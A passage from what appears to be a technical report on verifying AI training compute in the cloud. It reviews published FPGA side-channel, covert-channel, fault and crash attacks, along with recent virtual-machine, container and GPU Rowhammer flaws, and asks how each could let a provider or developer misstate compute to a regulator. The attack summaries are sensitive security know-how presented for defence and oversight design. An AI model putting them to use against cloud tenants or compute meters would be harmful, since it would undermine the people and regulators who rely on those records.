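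The effect was much weaker on F1 than in the laboratory. In a related test, the shortest wires on an F1 chip changed by at most 0.2 picoseconds after 200 hours, compared with one to two picoseconds on a new board in an oven at 60°C. An attacker would also need to know exactly which wires had held the secret, and to get the same chip afterwards. Drewes and colleagues think both are realistic. Some designs are public, and they often reached the limit of available F1 machines in a region, which suggests that an attacker could rent all the remaining ones and wait for the right chip to be released. But a secret is at risk only if it stays in one place for many hours, as a key or a fixed set of weights might, but training data passing through the chip does not.

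Amazon promises customers that it will scrub the FPGA's state when they leave, and the scrub removes the design and the data but not the wear on the chip. This matters to a verifier because Amazon could still truthfully say it had erased the chip. Drewes and colleagues told Amazon about this in July 2022.

### Neighbours in one server

Customers who never share a chip may still share a server. An F1 server has eight FPGAs, which communicate with its two processors through PCIe, the standard high-speed connection for add-on cards. *Cross-VM Covert- and Side-Channel Attacks in Cloud FPGAs*, by Giechaskiel, Tian and Szefer, infers from measurements that two FPGAs, a solid-state drive and a network card share each link. When one customer sends a lot of data over a link, the other customer's transfers slow down.

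The researchers rented separate virtual machines on the same server and used this slowdown to send 20,000 bits per second between them, with 99% accuracy. At that rate, more than 2,000 times as fast as the earlier channels between boards, a gigabyte would take less than five days to send. They could also detect when a neighbouring virtual machine started up and slow down the loading of its designs. The method uses only ordinary reads and writes and needs no unusual circuit, so an inspection of the design would find nothing suspicious.

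The slowdown can also cause a provider that assumes a fixed utilization to overestimate how much computing a neighbour did. The neighbour still pays for the same number of hours on the chip, but the chip does less work in that time if the work depends on the slowed transfers.

La and colleagues crashed Amazon's F1 machines with a design that required 369 watts. Amazon limits F1 designs to 85 watts, according to Drewes and colleagues, but this one got past all of Amazon's barriers and crashed the machine as soon as it started. The team identified individual chips when they came back into service, and found that crashed machines were unavailable for between about one hour and more than 200 hours. The researchers had rented the machines themselves, so the direct damage was to Amazon. They warn that a voltage drop or excess heat might also affect neighbouring machines that share a power supply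 or cooling.

| What the parties shared | Result | What it breached | Where it ran | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip, at the same time | AES key from 5,000 traces | Confidentiality | Laboratory | Zeitouni and colleagues |
| One chip, at the same time | Faults in AES, then the key | Integrity, then confidentiality | Laboratory | Zeitouni and colleagues |
| One chip, at the same time | AES key from 500,000 traces | Confidentiality | Commercial cloud, researchers on both sides | Glamočanin and colleagues |
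| One chip, at the same time | AES key through arithmetic blocks | Confidentiality | Laboratory | Zhang, Zou and colleagues |
| One chip, at the same time | Colour images | Confidentiality | Laboratory | Etim and colleagues |
| A power supply | Covert channel, about 6 bits per second | Confidentiality | Laboratory | Giechaskiel and colleagues |
| One chip, in turn | Covert channel through heat | Confidentiality | Research cloud, researchers on both sides | Zeitouni and colleagues |
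| One board, in turn | Data left in memory | Confidentiality | Research cloud, researchers on both sides | Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues |
| One chip, in turn | Values read from wear | Confidentiality | Commercial cloud, researchers on both sides | Drewes and colleagues |
| A PCIe link | Covert channel, 20,000 bits per second; slower neighbours | Confidentiality and availability | Commercial cloud, researchers on both sides | Giechaskiel and colleagues |
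| Nothing but the provider's pool of machines | Crashed machines | Availability | Commercial cloud | La and colleagues |

The researchers had planted every secret they recovered in these experiments, and they did not steal a key or an image from an unsuspecting customer. Most of the results concern confidentiality. A stolen key does not change how many chips a customer rented or for how long, but it would matter to a compute record if it were the key that signs the record. Faults and crashes affect the record more directly, because they change how much useful work a chip does in the hours billed.

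### Defences and what they miss

A provider can try to keep dangerous circuits off the chip. Amazon's ban on combinational loops stops the simplest sensors and power-wasting circuits. But researchers have built others without such loops, and the sensors they used to recover the AES key and to measure the wear on F1 both passed Amazon's checks. A stricter ban would catch more of these circuits but also reject more legitimate designs. For example, Zhang, Zou and colleagues suggest timing checks for arithmetic blocks, but note that these would restrict ordinary customers and that attackers can get around them.

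Bitstream scanners reconstruct a circuit from its configuration file and search it for suspicious structures, much as antivirus software searches a program. La and colleagues extended such a scanner to large data centre chips in 2021 and said that it could prevent virtually all the side-channel attacks demonstrated by then, but this was four years before the sensor made of arithmetic blocks appeared. Stojilović and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a harmful circuit can look just like a useful one. Researchers have caused faults by running many ordinary AES circuits. Scanning also requires access to the customer's design, which some customers want to keep secret from the provider.

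The provider can monitor voltage while a design runs instead of judging the design in advance. Provelengios and colleagues built a system for an Intel Stratix 10 that finds the circuit causing a voltage drop and stops its clock within 20 microseconds. This is just fast enough to prevent a crash, since an attack can crash the same type of board in as little as 20 microseconds. It is too slow to prevent every fault, because an attacker can cause one within a few microseconds. Monitoring also doesn't protect against a tenant who only eavesdrops, because eavesdropping uses very little power.

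Noise can make a circuit's power use harder for an attacker to read. Krautter and colleagues generated it by surrounding the circuit with a fence of oscillators that switch on and off. The fence takes up space on the chip, and engineers have to determine its size by experiment for each type of FPGA and each application. It also uses the same kind of loops that Amazon rejects in customers' designs, so Amazon would have to install the fence itself or make an exception. Masking, another defense, mixes random numbers into the calculation so that the power use no longer follows the real data. It also takes up space, designers have to adapt it to each cipher, and more elaborate attacks can still succeed.

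Etim and colleagues tried a lower-overhead defence for images. They replaced each pixel value with a similar one that has a different number of ones in binary, which changes the power needed to process it. The victim's model lost considerably more accuracy than the attacker's. An attacker who retrained on the altered images also regained accuracy at the strongest setting, because the replacement rule was public and the same for every image. Etim and colleagues conclude that a robust defence would need random changes, or changes that depend on the image.

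A provider can remove leftover heat by leaving the chip idle for a few minutes between tenants, or by bringing it to a fixed temperature before the next customer arrives. Wear takes much longer to fade. In the laboratory, wires that had held ones needed 30 to 50 hours to recover, and wires that had held zeros needed more than 200. Drewes and colleagues suggest that providers hold back returned chips for days, weeks or longer. Waiting 200 hours after every 200-hour rental would leave the chip idle half the time. Customers can protect themselves without leaving the chip idle, for instance by inverting a stored secret every hour so that neither value leaves a trace, although this complicates their designs.

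Data left in memory is the simplest problem to fix because the provider can overwrite it. Amazon does this on F1. The standard software for Xilinx and Intel boards leaves it to the user, so a provider that relies on the default settings may unknowingly expose its customers' data.

Stojilović and colleagues compared defences against electrical attacks and found that few work against more than one type. To share chips safely, a provider would have to combine several defences, losing some space, speed or flexibility to each.

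### Whether a shared chip can isolate its tenants completely

Zeitouni and colleagues concluded in 2020 that complete isolation at the physical level is "fundamentally not possible" on a spatially shared FPGA. They cite the shared power supply, tenants' freedom to load any circuit, and the lack of a foolproof way to tell harmful circuits from harmless ones. While these conditions hold, some tenant will find a way to affect or observe another. Later work supports their conclusion, because researchers have kept finding sensors that existing checks were not designed to detect.

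The conclusion depends on tenants being free to load any circuit. Some providers offer an FPGA only as a ready-made service, for example to run a particular machine learning model. The customer then supplies data but no circuit, and so cannot build a voltage sensor. But customers who rent a whole FPGA usually do so to design their own circuits, so a provider that removed this freedom would lose much of the business.

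A simpler defense is for providers not to share chips between tenants. La and colleagues found in 2021 that no major cloud company shared them, and Etim and colleagues say the same of Amazon's current F1 and F2 services. This rules out every attack in the table that needs two tenants on one chip at the same time, including all those that recovered AES keys. It does not help against wear, leftover data, PCIe traffic or crashes. A customer can avoid the PCIe problem by renting the largest F1 machine, which includes all eight FPGAs in the server.

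The policy of exclusive use may not last, because chips are getting larger and many customers do not need a whole one. In 2023, Stojilović and colleagues expected providers to move towards sharing. Zeitouni and colleagues ask that any provider that shares chips tell its customers, warn them of the risks, and let them pay for a chip of their own. A verifier would also need to know whether customers shared the chips on each machine in a compute record. The provider decides whether to grant exclusive use each time it assigns a customer to a machine, so the evidence is in its scheduling records, and inspecting the chip afterwards would not reveal it.

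## Who the adversary is: isolation guarantees compared with compute attestation

Security researchers start from an adversary model, which states who might attack, what that attacker can do, and what needs protection. A defence designed for one adversary may be useless against another. Tenant isolation protects a cloud provider's customers from each other but not from the provider, just as the lock on a hotel room keeps out other guests but not the manager, who has a key. A regulator that relies on a compute record also has to consider that the provider may be dishonest and that the tenant may be hiding something.

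### Whom the FPGA surveys want to protect

Zeitouni and colleagues list nine security concerns for cloud FPGAs. Seven are about protecting the tenant's data, including on the network, from compromised system software, from other tenants, and on its way to the FPGA. Which concerns apply depends on whom the tenant trusts. In a *performance-centric* setting, the tenant trusts the provider with its data and designs, so compromised system software is not a concern. In a *security-centric* setting, the tenant does not trust the provider, so all nine concerns apply and the provider has to offer assurances, such as a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator and other software.

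Providers may have good reasons to choose the security-centric model. Zeitouni and colleagues point out that it limits their liability for customers' data and attracts more business. If so, providers have a commercial incentive to know less about what their customers do.

In *Security of Cloud FPGAs*, Jin, Gohil and colleagues (2020) name four possible adversaries: the provider, a co-tenant, a company that supplies ready-made circuits, and the software that turns a design into a bitstream. A malicious provider could tap the link between the FPGA and the processor, copy a customer's design, or change the design while combining it with the shell. Early research on cloud security generally treated the provider as untrustworthy. One defence was fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, but its most important step can take hundreds or thousands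 of seconds.

Later research tends to treat the provider as the customer's partner. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the business model, since a provider that wants to make money has a reason not to attack its customers. Only a handful of the 35 papers they classify consider a malicious provider. This reasoning makes sense for data theft but not for compute records, because a provider that understates a customer's compute to a regulator does not harm that customer and may be helping it.

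*Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (Ahmed, Mandebi and colleagues, 2022) lists four threats: malicious circuits hidden in the tenant's own design, co-tenants on the same chip, tenants on neighbouring machines, and hostile network traffic. It does not list the provider as an adversary. It also describes physical attacks as rare, because the chips are inside protected data centres. That is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider, but a provider that owns the data centre has physical access to the chips.

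In *Secure FPGA Multi-Tenancy in the Cloud*, Dessouky, Sadeghi and Zeitouni consider both malicious clients and an untrusted provider or operator. They worry that the provider might pirate the client's circuit design. The tenant is therefore the party to protect whether or not the provider is trustworthy. Tenants can also be attackers, but their targets are other tenants or the provider's machines. Jin and colleagues consider collusion, in which a circuit supplier plants a leak and a co-tenant or the provider collects the data, but the victim is again the tenant.

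None of these lists includes a tenant that misstates its own usage. The closest is the last of the nine concerns in Zeitouni and colleagues' survey, which is that some companies selling ready-made circuits through the provider's marketplace want to monitor how customers use them. Presumably, a customer who pays per use would have a reason to hide some of that use.

The papers also leave out an outside verifier. Zeitouni and colleagues mention independent bodies that certify providers' compliance with security and privacy standards, but assume these bodies are trustworthy and exclude them from the analysis. Jin and colleagues name remote attestation as a future challenge, but they mean a feature that would let users check that nobody had altered their designs. In compute-use attestation, the signed report would go to a regulator, who may suspect the user as well as the provider.

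### How the interests change

A developer that must notify a regulator or pay for an audit once its compute passes a threshold may want its total to look lower. The provider may want the same if it fears losing a large customer, owns part of the developer, or is the same company. These conflicts of interest do not show that any provider has misreported. The right-hand column of the table is largely inference, since the FPGA surveys cover only isolation.

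| Party | Goal in tenant isolation | Possible goal in compute attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant (the AI developer) | Keep its data, designs and results safe | Prove an honest total, or make the total look lower |
| Co-tenant | Keep its own work safe, or attack a neighbour | Usually none, but it might let the developer use its account |
| Provider | Keep customers apart and protect its machines | Report correctly, or shield a valuable customer |
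| Chip manufacturer | Sell devices that keep keys and designs safe | Vouch for the identity of its devices |
| Verifier | Absent | Learn how much computing was done, for whom and where, without having to trust the tenant or the provider |

How much isolation helps depends on who is dishonest. If only the tenant is dishonest, the provider can measure compute use itself, and isolation keeps the tenant from interfering with the measurements. If only the provider is dishonest, the tenant can contradict it if the tenant has kept its own logs. If both are dishonest, the provider that promises isolation also writes the false record, so the verifier needs evidence that neither company controls.

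The same is true when a company that operates its own hardware hides training from a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari point out that such an operator can change the job schedule as well as the software. A promise to keep customers apart does not restrict the operator.

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers: securing infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers say, and enforcing rules. They count isolation as part of security, along with locks, guards and firmware updates. They judge that providers can support adequate security against low-end threats but not against well-resourced and persistent experts. A treaty body might well face such experts.

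As a verifier, the provider must act against its own customer, the developer, by flagging any mismatch between what the customer declared and what it ran. As an enforcer, the provider can also refuse service to a customer that breaks the rules. This works only if the provider is willing to risk losing that customer's business.

### What a breach would do to a compute record

The published attacks breached confidentiality, integrity or availability, but none targeted a compute record, so we can only infer how they would affect one.

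A breach of confidentiality matters mainly if the attacker steals the key that signs compute records. Anyone with a copy could sign a false record that the verifier could not tell from a real one. The theft would also let a dishonest developer dismiss a genuine record as a forgery. The provider should therefore keep the signing key off any chip that tenants share.

The known covert channels between machines are far too slow for training a model across machines that the provider counts as working on separate jobs. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each, one uncompressed exchange is 1.6 × 10^12 bits. At 20,000 bits per second, the speed researchers reached between customers on an Amazon F1 server, that exchange would take about two and a half years.

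Breaches of integrity matter more, depending on what the attacker changes. A fault in the meter changes the count, but a voltage drop that makes a tenant's circuit produce wrong results does not, unless the tenant repeats the work, because the chip has still carried out the operations. On a shared FPGA, a meter in the shell would draw its power from the same network as the tenants' circuits, so it might suffer the same faults. The fault attacks in the surveys had other targets, mainly ciphers and a random number generator. Attacks on the generator are still relevant because a device that makes its signing key from biased numbers ends up with a weaker key.

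An attacker could also corrupt a usage log in memory. One method is Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing one part of a memory chip flips bits nearby. Jin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an FPGA attached to a computer carried out this attack on main memory twice as fast as a program on the processor could, and caused four times as many bit flips. If the provider had already signed the log, the verifier would at least detect the damage.

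Zeitouni and colleagues describe a more direct threat, *task hiding*, in which an attacker bypasses the manager that loads designs onto the FPGA and loads an unregistered one. Their example is a design that damages the chip. For a compute record, the problem would be work on the chip that appeared in no log. Zeitouni and colleagues propose a separate security module outside the FPGA, which would authenticate both the circuit and the program that uses it. The same module could help a provider keep a complete log.

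Attacks on availability reduce the work a chip does, and an accurate meter would register the reduction. A meter that stops while the chips keep running is a harder problem, because the verifier has to decide what to assume about the gap. In the earlier example of a run on 38,000 H100s at 34% utilization for 90 days, suppose 5% of the utilization logs are missing. If the verifier counts the missing time as idle, the total is 0.94 × 10^26 operations. If it assumes the chips ran at their peak rate during that time, the total is 1.09 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold.

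If a verifier treats gaps in the meter's record as idle time, a developer benefits when its meter fails during use it wants to hide. Treating gaps as full use gives both companies a reason to keep the meter running, but it also penalises an honest developer if someone else caused the failure.

### The precedent of cloud billing

An invoice is also a usage statement that one party writes and another has to believe. Ahmed and colleagues report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology counts metered use among the five defining features of cloud computing. But providers meter what they want to charge for, which may be hours of access rather than the work a machine does in those hours.

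Zhou, Goel and colleagues (2011), in *Scheduler Vulnerabilities and Attacks in Cloud Computing*, showed how much isolation guarantees and compute attestation can differ. They studied Xen, a hypervisor that Amazon used in modified form for EC2, its virtual machine rental service. Xen's scheduler decides which virtual machine gets the processor at each moment. A flaw in how it accounted for processor time let one virtual machine take far more than its share, up to 98% of the time on a processor core in the laboratory.

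In the laboratory, three virtual machines shared a core, so each should have run a standard benchmark at about a third of full speed. The attacker's machine reached 85%, slowing the others.

The researchers then tried the same thing on EC2, using a computer Amazon had provided, with eight virtual machines on four cores. They believed Amazon capped its smallest virtual machines at 40% of a core, but they got up to 85%. This time the other virtual machines lost almost nothing, because Amazon's modifications protected them. Amazon later fixed the flaw, and the researchers confirmed the fix worked.

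EC2 isolated customers well, since one customer could not take processor time from another. Yet a compute record based on the cap would have been too low by a factor of about two. Amazon charged by the hour, so the invoice would have been the same, and no other customer would have had grounds to complain. Frontier developers rent whole chips, so this flaw would not hide a training run, but it does mean that a verifier cannot infer accurate metering from good isolation.

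Also in 2011, Sekar and Maniatis proposed *verifiable resource accounting*, in which a provider would use trusted computing mechanisms to prove how much a customer had used. In 2013, Chen and colleagues described ALIBI, a system that places a small monitor underneath the provider's software. The monitor measures the processor time and memory each virtual machine receives and reports the figures to the customer, who has to trust the monitor instead of the provider's accounts.

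*VERICOUNT* (Tople, Park and colleagues, 2019) assumes that both sides have an incentive to manipulate claims about usage. It describes a system meant to produce neutral figures that can settle a billing dispute. The system is for applications in Linux containers, which let several applications share one operating system while keeping them apart. It uses hardware and software isolation to protect the measuring code from people who would like to change it. This is closer to what a verifier needs than separation between customers.

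A regulator could not simply adopt a billing system, however, because billing relies on the customer and the provider having opposing interests. The customer objects if the figure is too high, and the provider loses money if it is too low, so a figure that both accept is fairly credible. With a compute threshold, both may prefer a low figure, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is accurate.

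The provider and the developer still have some conflict of interest over money, since the developer has to pay for the chips. If the two companies gave the regulator a low figure, they would still need the real one to settle the bill. A verifier would probably do better to ask for the records behind the invoices, which accountants and tax authorities may also see, than for a statement prepared for it. These records are less useful when a company runs its own data centre and sends no invoice, or when a provider has invested in the developer and the two settle part of the bill in some other way.

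### Seven assumptions behind a compute record

A verifier that accepts a compute record relies on at least seven assumptions. Tenant isolation supports only some of them.

| | Assumption | Does tenant isolation support it? | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chips charged to a tenant served only that tenant | Yes | The provider runs another customer's job on the same chips |
| 2 | The meter is beyond the tenant's control | Partly | The tenant uses more than the scheduler charges to it |
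| 3 | Other tenants cannot alter the usage or the record | Yes | A co-tenant corrupts the usage log |
| 4 | The reports come from identified, genuine devices | No | A program imitates the reports of a real chip |
| 5 | The provider cannot alter the records unnoticed | No | The provider deletes part of a log |
| 6 | The devices are where the record places them | No | A chip registered in one country is running in another |
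| 7 | The records cover all the relevant machines | No | The developer also trains in a data centre that nobody reported |

Assumptions 1 and 3 are close to what providers already promise. But a compute record has to cover a whole company, and isolation only separates accounts. If a developer opened two accounts under different names, the provider could isolate them perfectly and report each account's compute correctly without reporting the developer's total. To link the accounts, the provider would have to check its customers' identities.

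Assumption 2 depends partly on isolation, because the barriers that keep a tenant out of other tenants' machines also keep it out of the hypervisor or the shell, where the provider takes its measurements. But the customer in the EC2 experiment did not have to break through any barrier, because the scheduler's accounting was not accurate enough.

The remaining four are not about isolation. A provider could isolate its customers perfectly and still misstate a location or leave out a building. For assumption 7, a complete and honest record from one provider is not enough, because a developer can divide its training among several. Rahman and Tajdari note that detecting this depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own chips. Heim and colleagues want providers to standardise and combine their reports so that a divided run does not escape notice.

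Some security measures can even make a record harder to keep. Jin and colleagues mention providers that keep moving customers' virtual machines so that an attacker cannot stay close to a target. This improves isolation, but the provider would have to log every move, because a record that named only the first physical machine would be wrong after the first move.

The isolation assumptions also depend on the provider's scheduling records. If the provider can alter those records unnoticed, the verifier cannot be sure that the tenants were isolated either. This makes Assumption 5 more important than its place in the list suggests.

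The record is fully reliable only if all seven assumptions hold. If each independently had a 95% chance of holding, all seven would hold about 70% of the time. The assumptions are not independent, though, because one dishonest provider could break several together.

### Whether isolation hides what the verifier wants to know

Isolation works against the verifier when it also shuts out the provider, as in the security-centric setting, because the provider then knows less about what its customers are doing. Isolation only between tenants does not have this effect, since the provider still assigns the chips and can measure how busy they are.

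FPGA providers have already had to choose between confidentiality and oversight, because they cannot scan a design that the customer keeps secret. According to Dessouky and colleagues, customers are not allowed to encrypt their designs. Researchers have proposed that a trusted third party put a secret key into each FPGA before the provider installs it, so customers could encrypt a design for that chip alone. Zeitouni and colleagues object that customers would then have to trust the third party instead of the provider. The provider also could not tell whether the encrypted design contains a malicious circuit. Dessouky and colleagues raise the possibility that manufacturers and their design tools could enforce the rules instead, but this would give customers less flexibility.

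If Heim and colleagues are right that a provider can estimate total compute without reading a customer's code, but cannot check details such as the training data, the objection is weak for the total and strong for the details. The number format is an intermediate case because it is a detail that affects the total.

Measurement can become spying if it is too detailed. Rahman and Tajdari describe their GPU readings as privacy-preserving because the monitor has no access to code, weights or training data. But one of the readings is power draw, and attackers have used variations in power to extract keys from FPGAs. Those attacks relied on much faster sampling. Rahman and Tajdari take one reading per second, whereas the sensor that recovered an AES key from 5,000 traces took 24 million per second. A regulator might learn more about a training run from much more frequent readings, but the developer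 would have to accept more of this risk.

Providers also have reasons to conceal which physical machine a customer is using. Zeitouni and colleagues point out that customers who identify a particular FPGA by its physical characteristics learn something about the provider's infrastructure. A verifier, however, needs to know exactly which machines a developer used, so the provider would have to give the verifier this information while keeping it from customers.

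Heim and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for usage data. Regulators could obtain high-level utilization figures on request, while the provider would keep detailed records confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings required them. Spot checks might be enough for less risky activities, while riskier ones might need continuous monitoring.

Heim and colleagues also hope further research will lead to *confidential computing* services that let customers prove details about a job without revealing sensitive data. A developer could then keep the provider from seeing its workload and still answer the verifier's questions. The verifier would have to trust the hardware that produced the proof and would need a way to know that the proof covered the whole job.

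## Isolation on the clusters that train frontier models

Most of the FPGA attacks needed another tenant on the same chip, or at least in the same server. A frontier developer usually rents whole servers, so it shares them with no other tenant. This makes it easier for a provider to ensure that the chips charged to a tenant served only that tenant (assumption 1) and that other tenants cannot alter the usage or the record (assumption 3). But a tenant with a server to itself may also control most of the software on it, which makes it harder for the provider to keep the meter outside the tenant's control (assumption 2).

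### How developers rent training clusters

A server for AI training typically contains eight accelerators, so the 38,000 H100s in the earlier example would fill 4,750 servers. Heim and colleagues describe large AI workloads as running on dedicated, single-tenant infrastructure. A provider would gain little by adding a second customer to these servers, because training runs are already designed to keep every accelerator busy, and a slowdown on one server can hold up thousands of others.

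Customers with smaller jobs can also pay for exclusive use of a physical server. Amazon Web Services' *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes two such options, Dedicated Instances and Dedicated Hosts. With either one, only one customer at a time has virtual machines on the server, though another customer may have used it previously.

The provider can offer a server as a virtual machine or as bare metal. With a virtual machine, the provider's hypervisor runs underneath the tenant's operating system. If the server has only one tenant, the hypervisor no longer needs to separate tenants from each other, but it still separates the tenant from the provider. With bare metal, the provider runs no hypervisor, and the tenant is responsible for all the software. Heim and colleagues note that even then the provider keeps control of its network.

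AWS's bare metal customers have direct access to the server's processor and memory, according to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020). The software company VMware used this access to run its own hypervisor on AWS's machines. A tenant that does the same can divide a server into virtual machines that the provider did not create and may not know about.

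The servers in a training cluster exchange data over a high-speed network. Where several customers' clusters share switches, the provider configures the switches so that each customer's servers can reach only one another. This logical isolation holds only as long as the configuration is correct. The configuration also shows which servers could have worked on the same training run.

Customers still share other infrastructure. According to Stojilović and colleagues, tens of servers in a rack commonly share one rack-level power supply and the same switches. Customers may also store data on the same systems, and the whole building shares cooling and backup power.

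For a compute record, the most important shared part is the provider's management system, which assigns servers to customers and logs when each rental starts and ends. Small errors in its records can matter. At 34% utilization, the 38,000 chips perform just over 0.99 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the system had listed another 31 of the developer's servers under a different customer, the true total would be above 10^26.

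### What AWS claims, and who has checked

AWS says its isolation technology, the Nitro System, underlies every type of virtual machine that EC2 has launched since the beginning of 2018. Separate devices called Nitro Cards handle storage and networking, so this work does not run on the processors that customers use. A security chip checks the server's software at startup and lets AWS offer bare-metal servers. A small hypervisor assigns processor cores and memory to virtual machines.

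For most virtual machines, the hypervisor reserves whole cores and a fixed amount of memory for as long as the machine runs. Two customers never use the same core at the same time, although some share the processor's last-level cache, a store of recently used data. In a cheaper class of virtual machines, meant for light work, customers may take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears any data the previous customer left there. Reserved cores should also prevent the kind of error that researchers exploited on EC2 in 2011 to get a virtual machine more processor time than its cap allowed.

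All of this is about processors, memory, storage and networking. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) has only one line on GPUs and similar chips, which claims that AWS enforces confidentiality "across hardware platforms and AI accelerators by design".

AWS hired the British security company NCC Group in late 2022 to review the Nitro System's architecture, and *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) announced the result. *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* (Liguori) lists the seven claims that NCC Group affirmed. Four are that AWS has no mechanism for its employees to log in to a server, or to read customers' content on a server, on encrypted storage or on the network. The other three are that administrative commands always require authorization, that AWS always logs them, and that servers run only tested and signed software.

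The last three claims are useful to a verifier because they make it harder for one dishonest employee to tamper with a server unnoticed. They offer less protection against dishonesty by AWS as a company, since AWS signs the software and keeps the logs. None of the seven claims concerns how many chips a customer used or for how long. NCC Group reviewed only the design of the administrative commands and the processes for building and managing them, so its review does not establish that every server in use follows that design.

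The limits that AWS says it places on employee access could even make a compute record less detailed, as in the security-centric setting, because they leave AWS with fewer ways to find out what a server was doing.

AWS has since gone further with the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program inside the hypervisor that controls all access to a virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices. Mulligan (2025) announced it to researchers in December 2025, in *Nitro Isolation Engine*. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, explains that AWS checked it by formal verification, a mathematical proof about a model of the program. The proof covers all possible inputs and states, while ordinary testing covers only some.

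Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, all checked by computer. To prove confidentiality, they show that an observer outside a virtual machine sees the same thing whatever private data the machine holds, except for disclosures the rules permit. To prove integrity, they show that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of another unchanged.

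This strongly supports assumption 3 on the servers it covers, but other servers matter more here. The engine runs on machines with Graviton5, AWS's own general-purpose processor. When Chong and colleagues presented the work at a 2026 conference, the proofs did not yet cover the management of PCI devices, which include most GPUs. In slides, Wilson describes the engine as enforcing isolation "across all AWS workloads", a broader scope than Saidi reports.

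The proofs also assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, so they would not rule out a leak caused by a flaw in the processor. They do not cover billing, so AWS could isolate a virtual machine and still attribute it to the wrong customer. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

Microsoft's Azure Boost and Google's Titanium are comparable systems that also move storage and networking work onto dedicated hardware. *Microarchitectural Vulnerabilities in Heterogeneous Computing and Cloud Systems* (Weissman, 2024) describes this as a general shift among the major providers. The shift gives customers more processor time, but it makes isolation depend on the dedicated hardware as well as the processor.

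Independent researchers do not always confirm providers' claims. AWS recommends Firecracker, its software for running many small, short jobs side by side, as a secure way to separate tenants. Weissman found that it provided negligible protection against major classes of processor attack, and that AWS's recommended settings had gaps. Firecracker is not meant for frontier training, but the example shows why a verifier would want independent tests.

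### Isolation failures in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, broke the isolation between virtual machines on Google Cloud by combining two processor flaws known since 2018, L1TF and a partial form of Spectre. Such flaws let an attacker infer secret data from traces a processor leaves when it runs instructions ahead of time. The researchers showed that a customer could find out which other customers were on the same server and what programs they were running. They also extracted a web server's secret key and reported that an attacker can leak such data within hours.

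The researchers rented dedicated servers to avoid harming real customers, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* (2025). On AWS, they obtained only non-sensitive data belonging to the host. Saidi's *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* says that customers' data on Nitro was not at risk. VUSec agreed that there was no direct risk, although the attack weakened the system's security. Google and Amazon have both fixed the problem. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000, and Amazon had funded part of the work.

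A similar flaw, VMScape, became public in September 2025. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that a malicious virtual machine could read the memory of the program that manages it on the host. Ubuntu's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says the flaw affects hypervisors built on KVM, the virtualization component of Linux. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* lists all AMD Zen processors and older Intel processors as vulnerable. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* describes the fixes that Linux developers have released for the different processor families.

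Neither flaw changes how many operations a customer performs. A dedicated server also holds no other customer's data to steal. But the host's memory belongs to the provider. If the provider kept the key for signing compute records there, a tenant might be able to read the key and forge a record.

A flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets applications in containers use a GPU, was more serious for the host. Many AI services run different customers' containers on the same server, and TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) explains that a customer could break out of a container and take full control of the host. Researchers at the security company Wiz demonstrated the flaw at a hacking competition, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. The flaw affected every version of the toolkit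 up to 1.17.7, and upgrading fixes it.

The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 for the flaw and quotes an Nvidia advisory that lists data tampering as a possible consequence. A developer that has the whole server to itself can't use the flaw to attack other customers there. But if the provider runs its meter on the same host, the developer could use the flaw to tamper with the meter. That would undermine assumption 2, although security researchers discussed the flaw mainly as a danger to other customers.

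Rowhammer attacks, long a problem for ordinary computer memory, can also affect GPU memory. Tom's Hardware reported that earlier in 2026, researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory, and found most of them vulnerable. Nvidia advised turning on error correction, which can repair a single flipped bit and detect a second.

In August 2026, a team at the University of Toronto published GPUThor, an attack that works even with error correction. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that an ordinary program could take control of the host computer on each of four Nvidia workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. On the A6000, the attack forced the GPU to reset every two hours, ending every job on it, and within a day the card reported itself as defective. The team recorded 387 errors that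 the card detected but could not repair, and two where its repair silently produced a wrong value.

TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reports that the researchers told Nvidia about the attack in April, and later told Google, Microsoft and AWS. The researchers say a complete fix requires new hardware. Until then, they advise providers not to share a GPU between customers who don't trust each other. Nvidia recommends combining error correction with hardware limits on what memory a GPU can access, monitoring error reports, and restricting untrusted programs.

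Frontier developers mostly use data centre GPUs such as the H100, which have a different type of memory, HBM, in which the researchers found no flipped bits. The Next Web cites a report that an attacker might still be able to take over a machine with an A100, an older data centre GPU, and says that Nvidia has not confirmed or denied this. For now, GPUThor is stronger evidence against sharing workstation cards than against the reliability of training clusters.

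| Failure | Affected products | Consequence | Fix | Relevance to a dedicated training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1TF Reloaded (2025) | Google Cloud; to a lesser extent AWS | One virtual machine reads another's data | Google and AWS have patched it | No neighbour to spy on, but keys on the host may be at risk |
| VMScape (2025) | Linux KVM on AMD Zen and older Intel processors | A virtual machine reads the host program's memory | Linux updates | Same |
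| Container flaw (2025) | Nvidia Container Toolkit up to 1.17.7 | A container takes over the host | Upgrade | A meter on the host may be at risk |
| GPUThor (2026) | Four Nvidia workstation GPUs | Resets, wrong data, takeover of the host | None without new hardware; providers can avoid sharing GPUs | No bit flips found in HBM |

### Which FPGA lessons carry over

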